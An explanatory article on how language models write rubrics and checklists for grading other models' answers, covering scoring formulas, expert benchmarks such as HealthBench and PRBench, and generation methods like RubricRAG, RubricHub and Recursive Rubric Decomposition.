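# Model-generated rubrics and checklists for grading model outputs

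## What a model-written rubric is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and researchers now use them to grade answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can also write the rubric, usually a new one for each task. Developers use these model-written rubrics to compare models and, increasingly, to supply the reward when they train a model.

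Rubrics differ in how finely they divide quality. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish holistic rubrics, which give one overall grade, from analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the answer. Research on model-written rubrics mostly uses the atomic form. A rubric made up entirely of yes/no questions that count about equally is usually called a checklist.

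*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of someone asking a model to recommend a restaurant for a Tuesday dinner with a vegan friend in New York City. Many answers would do, but a good one has to meet the requirements in the rubric, which are that the restaurant is in New York City, opens on Tuesday night and has vegan options.

### The procedure

The generator is the model that writes the criteria. In the simplest version, its only input is the task. A prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instructs the generator to identify the type of task, outline what a strong answer would cover, list the most likely failures, and then write four to seven questions that a grader can check one at a time. The response model answers the task, normally without access to the rubric. A judge, also a language model, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and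 a short program adds up the verdicts.

One model can fill several of these roles. In the *Support Vector Rubrics* baseline, the judge writes its own rubric before applying it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses different models for each role. GPT-5.1 writes the criteria, eight other models write the answers, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini judges them.

The judge commonly sees one criterion at a time. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend a separate call for each criterion because a judge that grades several together tends to let a good impression on one affect its grades on the rest. This increases the number of calls. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above search results) against 41,180 medical criteria, using one request to GPT-4.1 for each criterion.

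Some methods also show the judge the task, and others don't. Tkachenko et al. and Wang et al. withhold it, assuming that a well-made criterion contains everything needed to apply it. The criterion "Gives the correct dose" doesn't meet that standard, because the judge would have to know the question and the dose.

### General and instance-specific criteria

Suppose a person who weighs 50 kg asks how much acetaminophen to take for a fever. The answer could be graded on the criterion "include all relevant clinical facts", which fits any medical question and can be reused thousands of times. But the judge then needs enough medical knowledge to work out which facts are relevant. A judge that does not connect dose with body weight will pass an answer that never mentions weight.

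The criterion "include guidance on acetaminophen dosage for 50 kg" is instance-specific, so it is useful for one question and hardly any other. The judge needs much less pharmacology to apply it, since it only has to check that the answer gives a dose for a 50 kg person. Whoever wrote the criterion needed most of the knowledge instead.

Even this wording lets a wrong dose through. Putting the right answer in the criterion fixes this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a rubric for a question about a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. One criterion requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of amount) of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. Another requires the calculation 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, the full requirement before the reduction for safety. A judge with no medical training could check both by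 reading the response. But the generator's mistakes also become part of the standard. If the generator had written 250 instead of 150, the judge would fail every correct answer.

A rubric can also draw on a shared set of criteria but vary by question. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, grouped similar physician-written criteria, condensed them into 29 reusable ones, and had a model pick those that apply to a given question. Experts also combine case-specific and shared criteria. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 clinical cases with 30 criteria each, about 42% of the criteria belong to a single case, while others, such as those on communication and safety, recur across many.

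### The score

Most rubrics attach a weight to each criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues have the generator label each one critical, major or minor, and convert the labels to weights of 5, 3 and 1. The score of an answer is then

$$\text{score}=\frac{w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_mv_m}{W_+}$$

where $m$ is the number of criteria, $w_1$ is the weight of the first criterion, and $v_1$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not, and so on down the list. The denominator $W_+$ is the sum of the positive weights, which makes 1 the highest possible score.

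A rubric for the acetaminophen question might have three criteria: the dose for 50 kg (weight 5), the daily maximum (weight 3) and advice on when to see a doctor (weight 1). An answer that omits the dose but covers the other two points scores (0 + 3 + 1)/9 = 0.44. With equal weights, it would score 2/3 = 0.67, which is too high for an answer that never tells the person how much to take.

Some rubrics also include criteria with negative weights, for things an answer should not do. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tax question to which a certain section of the US tax code is irrelevant, so an answer that discusses the section loses points. If the acetaminophen rubric had a criterion "states that the drug is safe with heavy drinking" with weight −6, and the answer above also made that claim, its score would fall to (3 + 1 − 6)/9 = −0.22.

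Implementations differ in how they handle scores below zero. Akyürek and colleagues average over all tasks first and then set the result to zero if it is negative, so a negative score on one harmful answer lowers the model's mean. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets each answer's negative score to zero separately, so a harmful answer lowers the mean no more than an empty one.

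The score also depends on how the criteria are worded. If the rubric replaces the −6 criterion with one that gives +6 to any answer that does *not* call the drug safe with heavy drinking, the same faulty answer gets 4/15 = 0.27 instead of −0.22. Akyürek and colleagues therefore offer a second formula, which subtracts the lowest attainable total from both the numerator and the denominator and gives 0.27 under either wording. Raw scores from rubrics with different shares of negative criteria are not directly comparable, and a ranking of answers to the same task under one rubric is safer to interpret than the score itself.

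### Why grade with criteria, and why let a model write them

In the older method, rubric-free judging, a model reads the question and the answer and returns a score, or reads two answers and picks the better one. This takes little compute, but *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) points out that a bare score or preference reveals little about why one answer is better. A common complaint is that length and polish sway such a judge because it hasn't been told what to look for. Rao and Callison-Burch note that direct scores can also cluster on one value, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and then hardly separate the answers. Criteria give the judge something definite to check, although a judge with a rubric still has biases.

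Experts are the obvious people to write criteria, and the best-known result is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Yang and colleagues, 262 doctors from 60 countries contributed to it. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied, doctors had written 85% each for a single conversation, and the rest were consensus criteria shared across conversations. About 30% of the 41,180 described content to avoid.

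PRBench does the same for law and finance, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. Other experts reviewed the criteria and endorsed 93.9% of them. ProfBench is smaller, with 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each of which calls for a report of several pages. Wang and colleagues barred its annotators from using language models at any stage. For the 1,346 professional tasks of *Xpertbench* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubrics and experts then revised them. Comparing generated rubrics with "expert" rubrics of that sort would probably understate the difference, because the experts started from criteria a model had chosen.

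Expert rubrics, which researchers treat as the reference, also have flaws. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped ProfBench's chemistry tasks from their experiments after finding vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. They also found that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly under its human-written rubrics. Either the doctors left out much that the rubrics reward, or the rubrics reward more than a doctor would think worth saying.

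The larger obstacle is the expert time needed to write rubrics by hand. An annotator spent 10 to 20 hours on each ProfBench task, including writing the task and grading three answers, and reviewers still marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. Criteria written for one question can't be reused for the next, so the work grows with the number of questions. Training takes many questions. The dataset in *Rubrics as Rewards* has 20,166, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. At one hour of expert time per question, writing those rubrics would take about ten working years. A model can draft them in a few calls per question.

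Generated rubrics have so far been worse than human-written ones. *From Cases to Criteria* reports that on RubricBench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, judges are about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics. A model that writes criteria may also omit the kinds of failure it commits itself. If it tends to leave out the daily maximum when it answers the acetaminophen question, it may leave it out of the rubric too, and then even a careful judge won't deduct points for the omission. One possible example is DeepResearch Bench, which Wang and colleagues cite. It is a collection of research tasks for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini then scored above 97% on all four of the benchmark's scales, by far the best result. But it may simply have been good at those tasks, or the reference answers alone could explain the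 result.

### How researchers measure whether a rubric is good

There is no direct test of a rubric's quality, so researchers compare its judgments with people's. One measure is accuracy on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers to the same task, the rubric gives each answer a score, and the researcher counts how often the chosen answer scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. Tkachenko and colleagues count only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10, because smaller gaps may be noise from the judge. If eight of ten pairs meet that threshold and the rubric agrees with people on six of them, its accuracy is 75%. Leaving out the other two pairs makes a rubric that clearly separates few pairs look better than it is.

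The other main yardstick compares a generated rubric with an expert rubric for the same task. The judge scores a set of answers under each, and Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar the two orderings are. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Say the expert rubric gives four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the generated rubric gives them 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The top two have changed places, so two answers are off by one rank each, and

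$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8$$

where $d$ is the difference in rank for each answer and $n$ the number of answers. The generated scores are all lower, but that makes no difference to ρ. Tkachenko and colleagues compute it over eight answers per task and average over the tasks. Two rubrics can also order answers alike while sharing few criteria, and for that reason some studies report recall, the share of the expert rubric's criteria that the generated rubric also contains.

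The judge also needs checking, because it can misapply a good rubric. Researchers compare its verdicts on single criteria with an expert's, often using Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders each pass 80% of criteria at random, they will agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 84% of the time, that is halfway from 68% to 100%, so κ is 0.5. Agreement between experts is often well below 1. Pairs of experts averaged 0.59 on PRBench, while experts on ProfBench reached 0.91 by a related measure for several graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the doctor-graded cases in HealthBench have exactly two graders, so when the two disagree, there is no majority verdict for the judge to match.

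## How a model writes the criteria and what material it is given

A generator that receives only the task has to base every criterion on the task's wording or its own training. Since 2024, researchers have tried giving the generator additional material, such as expert rubrics for similar questions, a reference answer, other models' answers, or people's choices between two answers. Each of these could add information to the rubric that the generator lacks, though each also has drawbacks.

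*AutoChecklist* (2026), a Python library that combines published checklist methods, instead groups generators into five types by reasoning strategy. None of the types is the obvious choice, since *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that the most useful way of writing a checklist varied with the judge and the task.

### The task alone

The simplest generators turn an instruction into yes/no questions, as Cook and colleagues did in *TICKing All the Boxes* (2024) with a method usually called TICK. Chen and colleagues describe it as extracting a flat checklist from the user's instruction, and according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), models then use the checklist to improve their own answers. For example, an instruction to write a 200-word summary in French without bullet points would yield one question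 each about length, language and bullet points. The generator needs no outside knowledge to write these, but it needs quite a lot for the acetaminophen question, because the wording doesn't mention a daily maximum.

*WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of real users' requests, has a separate checklist for each task because the tasks vary too much to share one. They often combine several constraints with a need for technical expertise or creativity, and people reviewed all of them by hand. An older benchmark, AlpacaEval, has about 20 requests for recipes, and a single checklist might do for most of those.

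In CheckEval (Lee and colleagues, 2024), people choose broad dimensions, such as coherence, and a model breaks each one into specific questions, writes variations and filters the result. The dimensions are the only input from outside the model. Choosing them takes little work, since one set can serve a whole type of task, but they contain no information about any particular prompt.

RocketEval (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a way to make judging cheaper. A model writes yes/no questions, a judge answers them, and the method reweights the questions before computing the final score. Reweighting can reduce the influence of a bad question but can't add a missing one. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) notes that small judges can reach a high correlation with human preferences with this method. This is consistent with the purpose of specific criteria, which is to reduce how much the judge needs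 to know.

Dhole's paper with Eugene Agichtein also prints a complete prompt and the rubric it produced. The prompt gives the model the role of "a physician-annotator creating evaluation rubrics for AI health assistants". The model must write a comprehensive set of criteria based only on the conversation and on what matters clinically, and assign each one a whole number of points. Points are positive for things a good response should do and negative for failures, with larger numbers for more important matters. The rest of the prompt specifies the output format.

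The question came from a woman in labor at a small rural health post without advanced equipment or a surgery unit, who asked what to do if there were complications. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, returned ten criteria, shortened here:

| Points | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 5 | Recommends immediate transfer to a facility with obstetric surgery if complications arise |
| 4 | Lists red flags, such as heavy bleeding or fetal distress |
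| 3 | Gives clear steps for arranging transport |
| 3 | Covers how to contact a referral center |
| 2 | Acknowledges uncertainty |
| −5 | Avoids suggesting home treatment without professional care |
| −4 | Does not downplay the urgency |
| −3 | Avoids interventions that need equipment the post lacks |
| −3 | Does not recommend waiting beyond 1–2 hours |
| −2 | Avoids definitive diagnoses without an examination |

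These are sensible but general. The HealthBench rubric for the same question has 14 criteria, and many of them require obstetric knowledge. The generated list lacks the criterion that awards 7 points for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and not to push it back in. It also lacks two that each take off 10 points, one for recommending techniques that a woman in labor can't perform on herself, such as the McRoberts maneuver (a way to free a baby's stuck shoulders), and one for recommending unverified treatments such as steam from boiled herbs.

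The generated list also has a more basic fault. All five negative criteria describe *good* behavior, so an answer loses 5 points for not suggesting home treatment. An ideal answer meets all ten criteria and scores (17 − 17)/17 = 0. A dangerous answer that meets none of them also scores 0, and an empty answer, which avoids every mistake, scores −1.

Dhole found that doctors' own answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics written from the task alone, against 0.366 under the doctors' rubrics. If many of the other rubrics have the same sign error, that would explain this result. Dhole attributes the weakness of these rubrics to generic and underspecified criteria. This rubric has that problem too, but a sign error does more damage than vagueness.

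Writing a rubric this way takes one model call. More elaborate prompting takes more calls but adds no new material. Chen and colleagues' Qworld, for example, expands each question step by step into a tree of yes/no criteria. This may draw out more of the generator's existing knowledge, but the criteria are still limited to that knowledge.

### Expert rubrics for similar questions

RubricRAG gives the generator expert rubrics for similar questions. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up relevant text and adding it to the prompt.) It searches a pool of questions that have expert rubrics, using an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can find texts with similar meanings. The closest matches and their rubrics go into the prompt as examples, 20 of them for HealthBench questions. The generator is again Qwen3-14B. Dhole tried smaller Qwen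 models first, but their output often broke the required format.

The experiments compare this with four alternatives. One is the task-alone prompt above, and another adds 20 randomly chosen questions with their rubrics. The other two train the generator. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce the expert rubrics word for word. Reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several rubrics for each question and reinforces those that receive a higher reward than the others in the group. The reward gives a weight of 5 to similarity to the expert rubric, 2 to diversity among the criteria, and 1 each to format and length.

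To measure similarity, Dhole finds the closest expert criterion for each generated criterion and averages the similarities, which gives a precision $P$. Doing the same from the expert side gives a graded form of recall, $R$, and the two combine into

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a rubric has two criteria whose best matches in the expert rubric score 0.8 and 0.4, and the expert rubric has a third criterion that matches nothing. Then $P$ is 0.6, $R$ is 0.4, and $F_1$ is 0.48. Dhole computes these scores once with measures of shared wording, such as ROUGE-1 (overlap in single words), and once with a small model that rates similarity of meaning.

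A separate test looks at scores. The judge grades one doctor-written answer per question, first with the expert rubric and then with the generated one, and Spearman's ρ compares the two sets of scores. The results on 300 HealthBench questions were:

| How the generator worked | Shared words (ROUGE-1) | Similar meaning | ρ with expert scores | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 0.231 | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
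| Random examples | 0.293 | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned on expert rubrics | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.551 | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| RubricRAG, with thinking | 0.304 | 0.558 | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| RubricRAG, without thinking | 0.331 | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Expert rubric | – | – | 1.000 | 0.366 |

RubricRAG without thinking, where the model writes the rubric without reasoning first, scores best on all three comparisons with the experts. On the HealthBench questions classed as hard, its similarity in meaning was 0.523, compared with 0.474 when the model was given only the task. On ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 research tasks with detailed rubrics, it scored 0.576, compared with 0.514 for the task alone. Random examples did slightly worse there (0.501) than no examples.

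Retrieval accounts for only part of the gain, though. With thinking on in both runs, ρ rises from 0.466 with random examples to 0.495 with RubricRAG. Switching thinking off raises RubricRAG's ρ further to 0.545, but it might have helped the run with random examples as well. Dhole suggests that the reasoning text is often noisy and misleads the generator.

ρ also means something different here from what it meant in the work of Tkachenko and colleagues, who ranked eight answers to the same question. Dhole's ρ compares scores across questions, with one answer to each. It indicates whether the questions on which a doctor's answer scores well under one rubric are those on which it scores well under the other. It doesn't tell us whether the generated rubric would put several answers to one question in the right order.

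In another test, the judge compared a doctor's answer with a bad one. It preferred the doctor's answer more often with RubricRAG's rubrics than with rubrics generated from the task alone or from random examples. But the bad answers came from a model that Dhole had instructed to follow rubrics for other, random questions, so almost any relevant rubric should catch them.

#### Why similarity to the expert rubric is a poor target

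The generator fine-tuned on the expert rubrics used more of the experts' words than the one given random examples. But its criteria were further in meaning from the experts' than those written from the task alone, and its ρ was no better than with random examples (0.457 against 0.466, too small a difference to matter with 300 questions). Dhole concludes that surface similarity is not a sufficient target and that researchers should evaluate rubrics by how well they support actual judging.

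The generator trained with reinforcement learning matched the fine-tuned one on shared words and scored slightly higher than the random examples on similarity of meaning, but its ρ of 0.331 was the lowest in the table, below even that of the task alone. So similarity of meaning, at least as a 4-billion-parameter model rated it, didn't predict useful scores either.

Text similarity can miss a dangerous error in a criterion. "Gives a maximum of 4,000 mg a day" and "gives a maximum of 40,000 mg a day" are almost identical, but the second would reward an answer that recommends a lethal dose. The similarity formula also ignores points, so a criterion whose points have the wrong sign can count as a perfect match, and it gives no extra weight to the criteria that separate good answers from bad ones.

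#### What the examples contribute

Dhole also found that RubricRAG missed fewer of the experts' criteria. The share that no generated criterion matched to at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 56.4% with the task alone to 41.2% with RubricRAG. The share of generated criteria without an expert counterpart fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. Dhole calls these unmatched criteria hallucinated, but a criterion that the experts didn't write may still be good. The share of pairs of generated criteria that were too similar to each other rose from 12.6% to 17.0%.

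The labor question shows both effects. RubricRAG's rubric has 12 criteria and fits the setting better. It rewards preparing for transport and monitoring her while she waits, and it penalizes advice that ignores the lack of equipment. Only one of its five negative criteria has the wrong sign, so an ideal answer scores 47/57 = 0.82 instead of 0. But three criteria concern transfer to a better-equipped hospital. An answer that omits the transfer misses two 10-point awards and takes a 10-point penalty, a difference of 30 points in a rubric with 57 positive points.

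The specific first aid is still missing, with nothing about the umbilical cord, massaging the uterus or the McRoberts maneuver. In this case the generator seems to have learned from the examples how doctors write criteria, which signs to use and how much the setting matters, but not the obstetrics. Even the random examples, which are unlikely to have contained much relevant to each question, raised the mean score from −0.035 to 0.397, close to the experts' 0.366.

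RubricRAG needs only a search and a longer prompt for each new question. Most of the work is in building the pool, because doctors had to write every rubric in it. The method can't be used in a field without such a pool, and when a question is unlike any in the pool, the retrieved rubrics help with little beyond the format.

*From Cases to Criteria* describes RubricDuo, a later method that uses a pool more thoroughly. It searches the pool by meaning and by shared keywords, combines the two rankings, and adds a set of evaluation concepts that recur across questions. The generator drafts a rubric from this material. RubricDuo then looks up past criteria that resemble each draft criterion, along with the questions they came from, and the generator uses them to refine the draft. Searching for each criterion separately could bring in a criterion about the umbilical cord from a question that is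 otherwise different.

### Reference answers, sample answers and several models

A reference answer can supply the facts for a rubric. According to Chen and colleagues, *Rubrics as Rewards* derives its criteria from reference answers, so a criterion like the one about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate doesn't have to depend on the generator's medical knowledge. The generator still has to pick out which parts of the answer are essential, and if the reference answer is wrong, the rubric will be too.

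*ResearchQA* (2025) is a collection of research questions from 75 fields. The questions and their reference answers come from published survey articles. A model writes one set of criteria from the question alone and another from the question and the reference answer. It uses three prompts, which ask for specific findings, depth, and citations of particular articles. The same model then merges the two sets, removes duplicates, ranks the remaining criteria by importance and keeps the top ones, about 7.5 per question.

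The survey can contribute a finding or an article that the generator has not encountered. Because experts have already written the surveys, the material takes almost no extra work to obtain. The ranking is the weak point, because the model that lacks the knowledge also judges which criteria are important. It could drop a criterion from the survey in favor of a more familiar one of its own.

Criteria can also come from other documents. Chen and colleagues list methods that turn the structure of court judgments into legal rubrics and others that take criteria from web pages.

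#### Sample answers

A generator can also read ordinary answers of unknown quality. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a prompt for this. The generator receives the task and a set of responses, and must write pass/fail criteria that are specific to the task and that a judge can apply consistently. It may include only criteria it is confident about, and they must not answer the question or repeat any of the responses.

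Under that last rule, the criterion can't state the dose, so the judge has to know it, but the generator also can't introduce a wrong one.

Sample answers can draw the generator's attention to mistakes that responses actually make and that it wouldn't have thought of. If one of five answers to the acetaminophen question says the drug is safe with heavy drinking, the generator can write a criterion against that claim, provided it recognizes the claim as false. Omissions are harder to catch. The generator can notice that four answers leave out the daily maximum if the fifth includes it, but if all five leave it out, nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing. Developers have to produce the sample answers first, but those comparing several models already have them.

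#### RubricHub

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, combine all of this. They wrote rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat, without expert annotators. They argue against writing criteria from the question alone because such criteria tend to be generic, hallucinated or barely related to real answers.

The generator first receives the question, a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. The principles include checking one thing per criterion, avoiding vague words such as "good", and writing between 3 and 25 criteria. The prompt describes the reference answer as authoritative and instructs the generator to write criteria that require the same rigor and completeness from other answers.

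Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, do this independently, and a further prompt merges their rubrics. It merges two criteria only when they mean exactly the same thing, so "check spelling" and "check grammar" remain separate. If merged criteria had different weights, the higher weight is kept. The strict merging rule keeps the lists long, with an average of more than 30 criteria per question in medicine and writing.

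Finally, a model compares two strong answers and writes stricter criteria that the better one should pass and the other should fail. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles a particular edge case within a given running time. Li and colleagues added this step because good answers otherwise all score near the top of the scale. With the stricter criteria, Qwen3-235B, one of the stronger models they tested, averaged only about 0.6.

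One of the rubrics is for a patient whose right foot turns red when it touches the floor, some time after ankle surgery. An answer earns 10 points for explaining that the likely causes are gravity and changes in circulation after surgery, 8 for connecting the color to the operation and the weeks in a cast, and 10 for giving warning signs that need urgent attention, such as calf tenderness or a cold, pale foot. This rubric is much more specific than Qwen3-14B's rubric for the woman in labor.

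To measure what each step adds, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on rubrics from each stage and tested the trained model on two medical benchmarks:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, simple generation | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Adding principles and a reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Adding other models' criteria | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Adding stricter criteria from two strong answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

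The scores rise at every step, but they measure rubric quality only indirectly, through a model trained on the rubrics. Agreement with expert rubrics might have followed a different pattern. The first step added both the principles and the reference answer, so it is unclear how much of that gain is due to the reference. Two of the gains on HealthBench are only 1.2 points, and the table gives no error ranges.

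Pooling can fill gaps, because Gemini may include a criterion that GPT-5.1 omits. Li and colleagues write that it also eliminates the bias of a single source, but models trained on much the same text may omit the same criteria, and pooling doesn't fix omissions they share. The last step has a similar limit, because the two strong answers that the model studies are those that score highest under the rubrics written so far. If no rubric mentions the daily maximum, an answer that states it gets no credit for it and is no more likely to be selected.

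The cost comes from calls to expensive models. With two generators, each question needs at least two drafts, a merge and a round of stricter criteria, or 440,000 calls for the whole dataset, not counting the answers and the grading. This still costs far less than using experts.

### Human preferences

People can also contribute by choosing the better of two answers, which takes much less time than writing a rubric. But they don't give a reason for their choice, so a model has to work out why they made it.

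*Auto-Rubric* (2025) is one attempt to extract reasons from such choices. It starts from the premise that earlier automated methods often produced noisy, redundant and poorly aligned rubrics. Chen and colleagues group it with methods that analyze the differences between preferred and rejected responses. It aims to produce a set of general criteria that apply to many tasks, so that new questions need no further rubric writing. However, general criteria leave more of the work to the judge, as the example of "include all relevant clinical facts" showed.

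OpenRubrics (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same contrast to create training data for a generator. According to *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a model writes rubrics by contrasting answers, and a filter then checks that they are consistent with the preferences, so a rubric that favors the rejected answer would fail. The method requires curated rubrics and then a training run, and building the dataset takes the most work.

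Suppose people preferred an answer that gives the daily maximum to one that doesn't. A model that compares the two can write the criterion even if it would never have produced it unprompted. But the preferred answer probably differs in other ways. It may be longer, friendlier or more neatly laid out, and a criterion that rewards any of these also passes the filter. Separating the real reason from the accidental ones requires many pairs in which such features vary independently.

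#### Training a generator on experts' choices

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected human preferences between long reports that models wrote after searching the web. Models wrote several reports for each question, and the researchers kept the best two. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged the pairs, with at least three voting on each. They made 5,651 comparisons, with about 17,000 individual votes.

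Lv and colleagues trained two Qwen models with GRPO to write a weighted rubric for each question. A judge rated two reports on the question from 1 to 10 on every criterion. The rubric generator received a reward of +1 if the report that experts preferred had the higher weighted average, and −1 otherwise. They also added a penalty for breaking the required format and a smaller reward term based on a model's rating of the rubric's logic, coverage and relevance.

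They tested the rubrics on pairs that they had held back from training. The table shows how often each method favored the report that the experts preferred, in percent:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring without a rubric | 53.8 | 54.0 | 60.3 |
| Rubric from a prompt | 56.1 | 58.5 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-5's rubrics | 59.8 | 59.6 | – |
| GRPO, model's rating only | 61.0 | 61.5 | – |
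| GRPO, human preferences only | 64.6 | 64.8 | – |
| GRPO, combined reward | 65.2 | 65.7 | – |

A single rubric written by people for all questions scored 48.8%, no better than chance. GPT-5 gained half a point from writing its own rubric, which is well within the sampling error of about two points on each figure (the test set has about 565 pairs). Learning to imitate GPT-5's rubrics brought the smaller models almost to GPT-5's level. The human preferences raised their scores by a further four to six points, which is the clearest evidence in these studies that outside material can add something a strong model doesn't supply when prompted.

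Two experts chose the same report only 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical upper limit, which would put 65.7% close to the best anyone could achieve. But a good rubric could exceed that limit, because the correct answer in the test is the majority of three votes, which is less noisy than a single vote. Experts also agreed more on law (κ of 0.50) than on the arts (0.35), and a single limit for all topics doesn't show this difference.

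The generator learned only from the kinds of mistakes that appear in the pairs. Reviewers and a model removed reports with evident factual errors, disorganized citations or superficial summaries before the experts saw them. Lv and colleagues wanted close comparisons because obvious ones teach little about fine distinctions. As a result, the preferences include hardly any cases where experts rejected a report for an obvious error. If the generator tends to overlook such errors, this training does little to correct that.

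The reward also depends on the judge, Qwen3-235B. A rubric gets +1 when the judge applies it and reaches the experts' verdict, whatever the reason. The generator could learn wording that suits this judge but works less well with another.

Lv and colleagues describe the human work as a one-time effort that serves all later questions. They trained the generator on 8 GPUs and used another 192 to run the judge, both for this training and for training the report-writing models. Once the generator is trained, writing a rubric for a new question takes one call to a fairly small model.

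#### Letting a model supply the reward

Wang and Blanco (2026) fine-tune a generator repeatedly, with rewards from a meta-judge, a judge that evaluates the grading itself. They report that the generator outperformed all existing baselines at choosing between two answers and at scoring single ones. Their 14-billion-parameter generator also wrote better rubrics than a much larger proprietary model. But if the meta-judge is a language model that doesn't rely on human labels, the only outside influence on the rubrics is the meta-judge's own standard for a good criterion. That could still help if recognizing a good criterion is easier than thinking of one. This setup requires computing power but no paid experts.

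*Rubrics on Trial* also avoids the training run. A fixed model proposes rubrics for each question and compares them using pairs of synthetic answers. The method therefore needs no preference labels, but it has to run new comparisons for every question.

Generated rubrics are also used to train new generators. *GenRubric* (2026) describes generators of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters trained on 180,000 examples from RubricHub and 27,000 more synthesized with an adapted version of the same procedure. A small model can learn a lot from these examples, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini have more knowledge than it does. But where both of those models leave out the same kind of criterion, the new generator learns to leave it out too.

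## How draft criteria are selected, added and removed

A first draft usually needs revision, whatever material the generator had. Some criteria are so basic that every answer passes, such as "names the drug" in a rubric for the acetaminophen question. Others pass worse answers more often than better ones. The draft may also omit a necessary criterion or word one too loosely. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives one example in which a missing criterion lets a factual error through and another in which a vague criterion lets an incorrect answer pass.

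William Shen and colleagues at Meta measured how much a poor draft can reduce a judge's accuracy in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. GPT-4o had to pick the better answer in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and code. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the task alone. Ties may be part of the reason the second result is worse than guessing. The paper counts an answer as preferred only if it scores higher, so if both answers meet every criterion, neither is preferred and the pair may count as an error.

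Faults like these are hard to spot by reading a rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* describes a case in which comparing the text of two rubrics favored the one that led to the worse answer. Many revision methods therefore test the draft on sample answers and look at which ones pass.

### The strong-weak edge

Human preferences would show which criteria point the wrong way, but most tasks have none. Shen and colleagues used a substitute. They took answers from two models of clearly different ability, assumed that the stronger model's answers were better, and discarded any criterion that favored the weaker model. Tkachenko and colleagues turned this check into a number, the strong-weak edge:

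$$e=\frac{p_s}{n_s}-\frac{p_w}{n_w}$$

A criterion's edge is $p_s/n_s - p_w/n_w$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers from the stronger model, $p_s$ is the number of those that pass the criterion, and $n_w$ and $p_w$ are the same counts for the weaker model. Suppose four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers pass the criterion "states the daily maximum". Its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. "Names the drug", which all eight answers pass, has an edge of 0. A criterion that two strong answers and all three weak ones pass has an edge of 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, and it probably rewards the wrong thing.

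The edge reflects any difference between the two models, whether or not it is a difference in quality. If the stronger model uses headings more often than the weaker one, the criterion "uses headings" will have a positive edge. A criterion for something the stronger model leaves out will have an edge near zero or below, however important the criterion is.

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen and colleagues built their check into a procedure called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). The generator first reads the task and eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes a rubric. If more than two of the answers pass a criterion, the generator splits it into narrower ones. For example, "Explains how to take the drug" might become separate criteria for the dose, the time between doses and the daily maximum.

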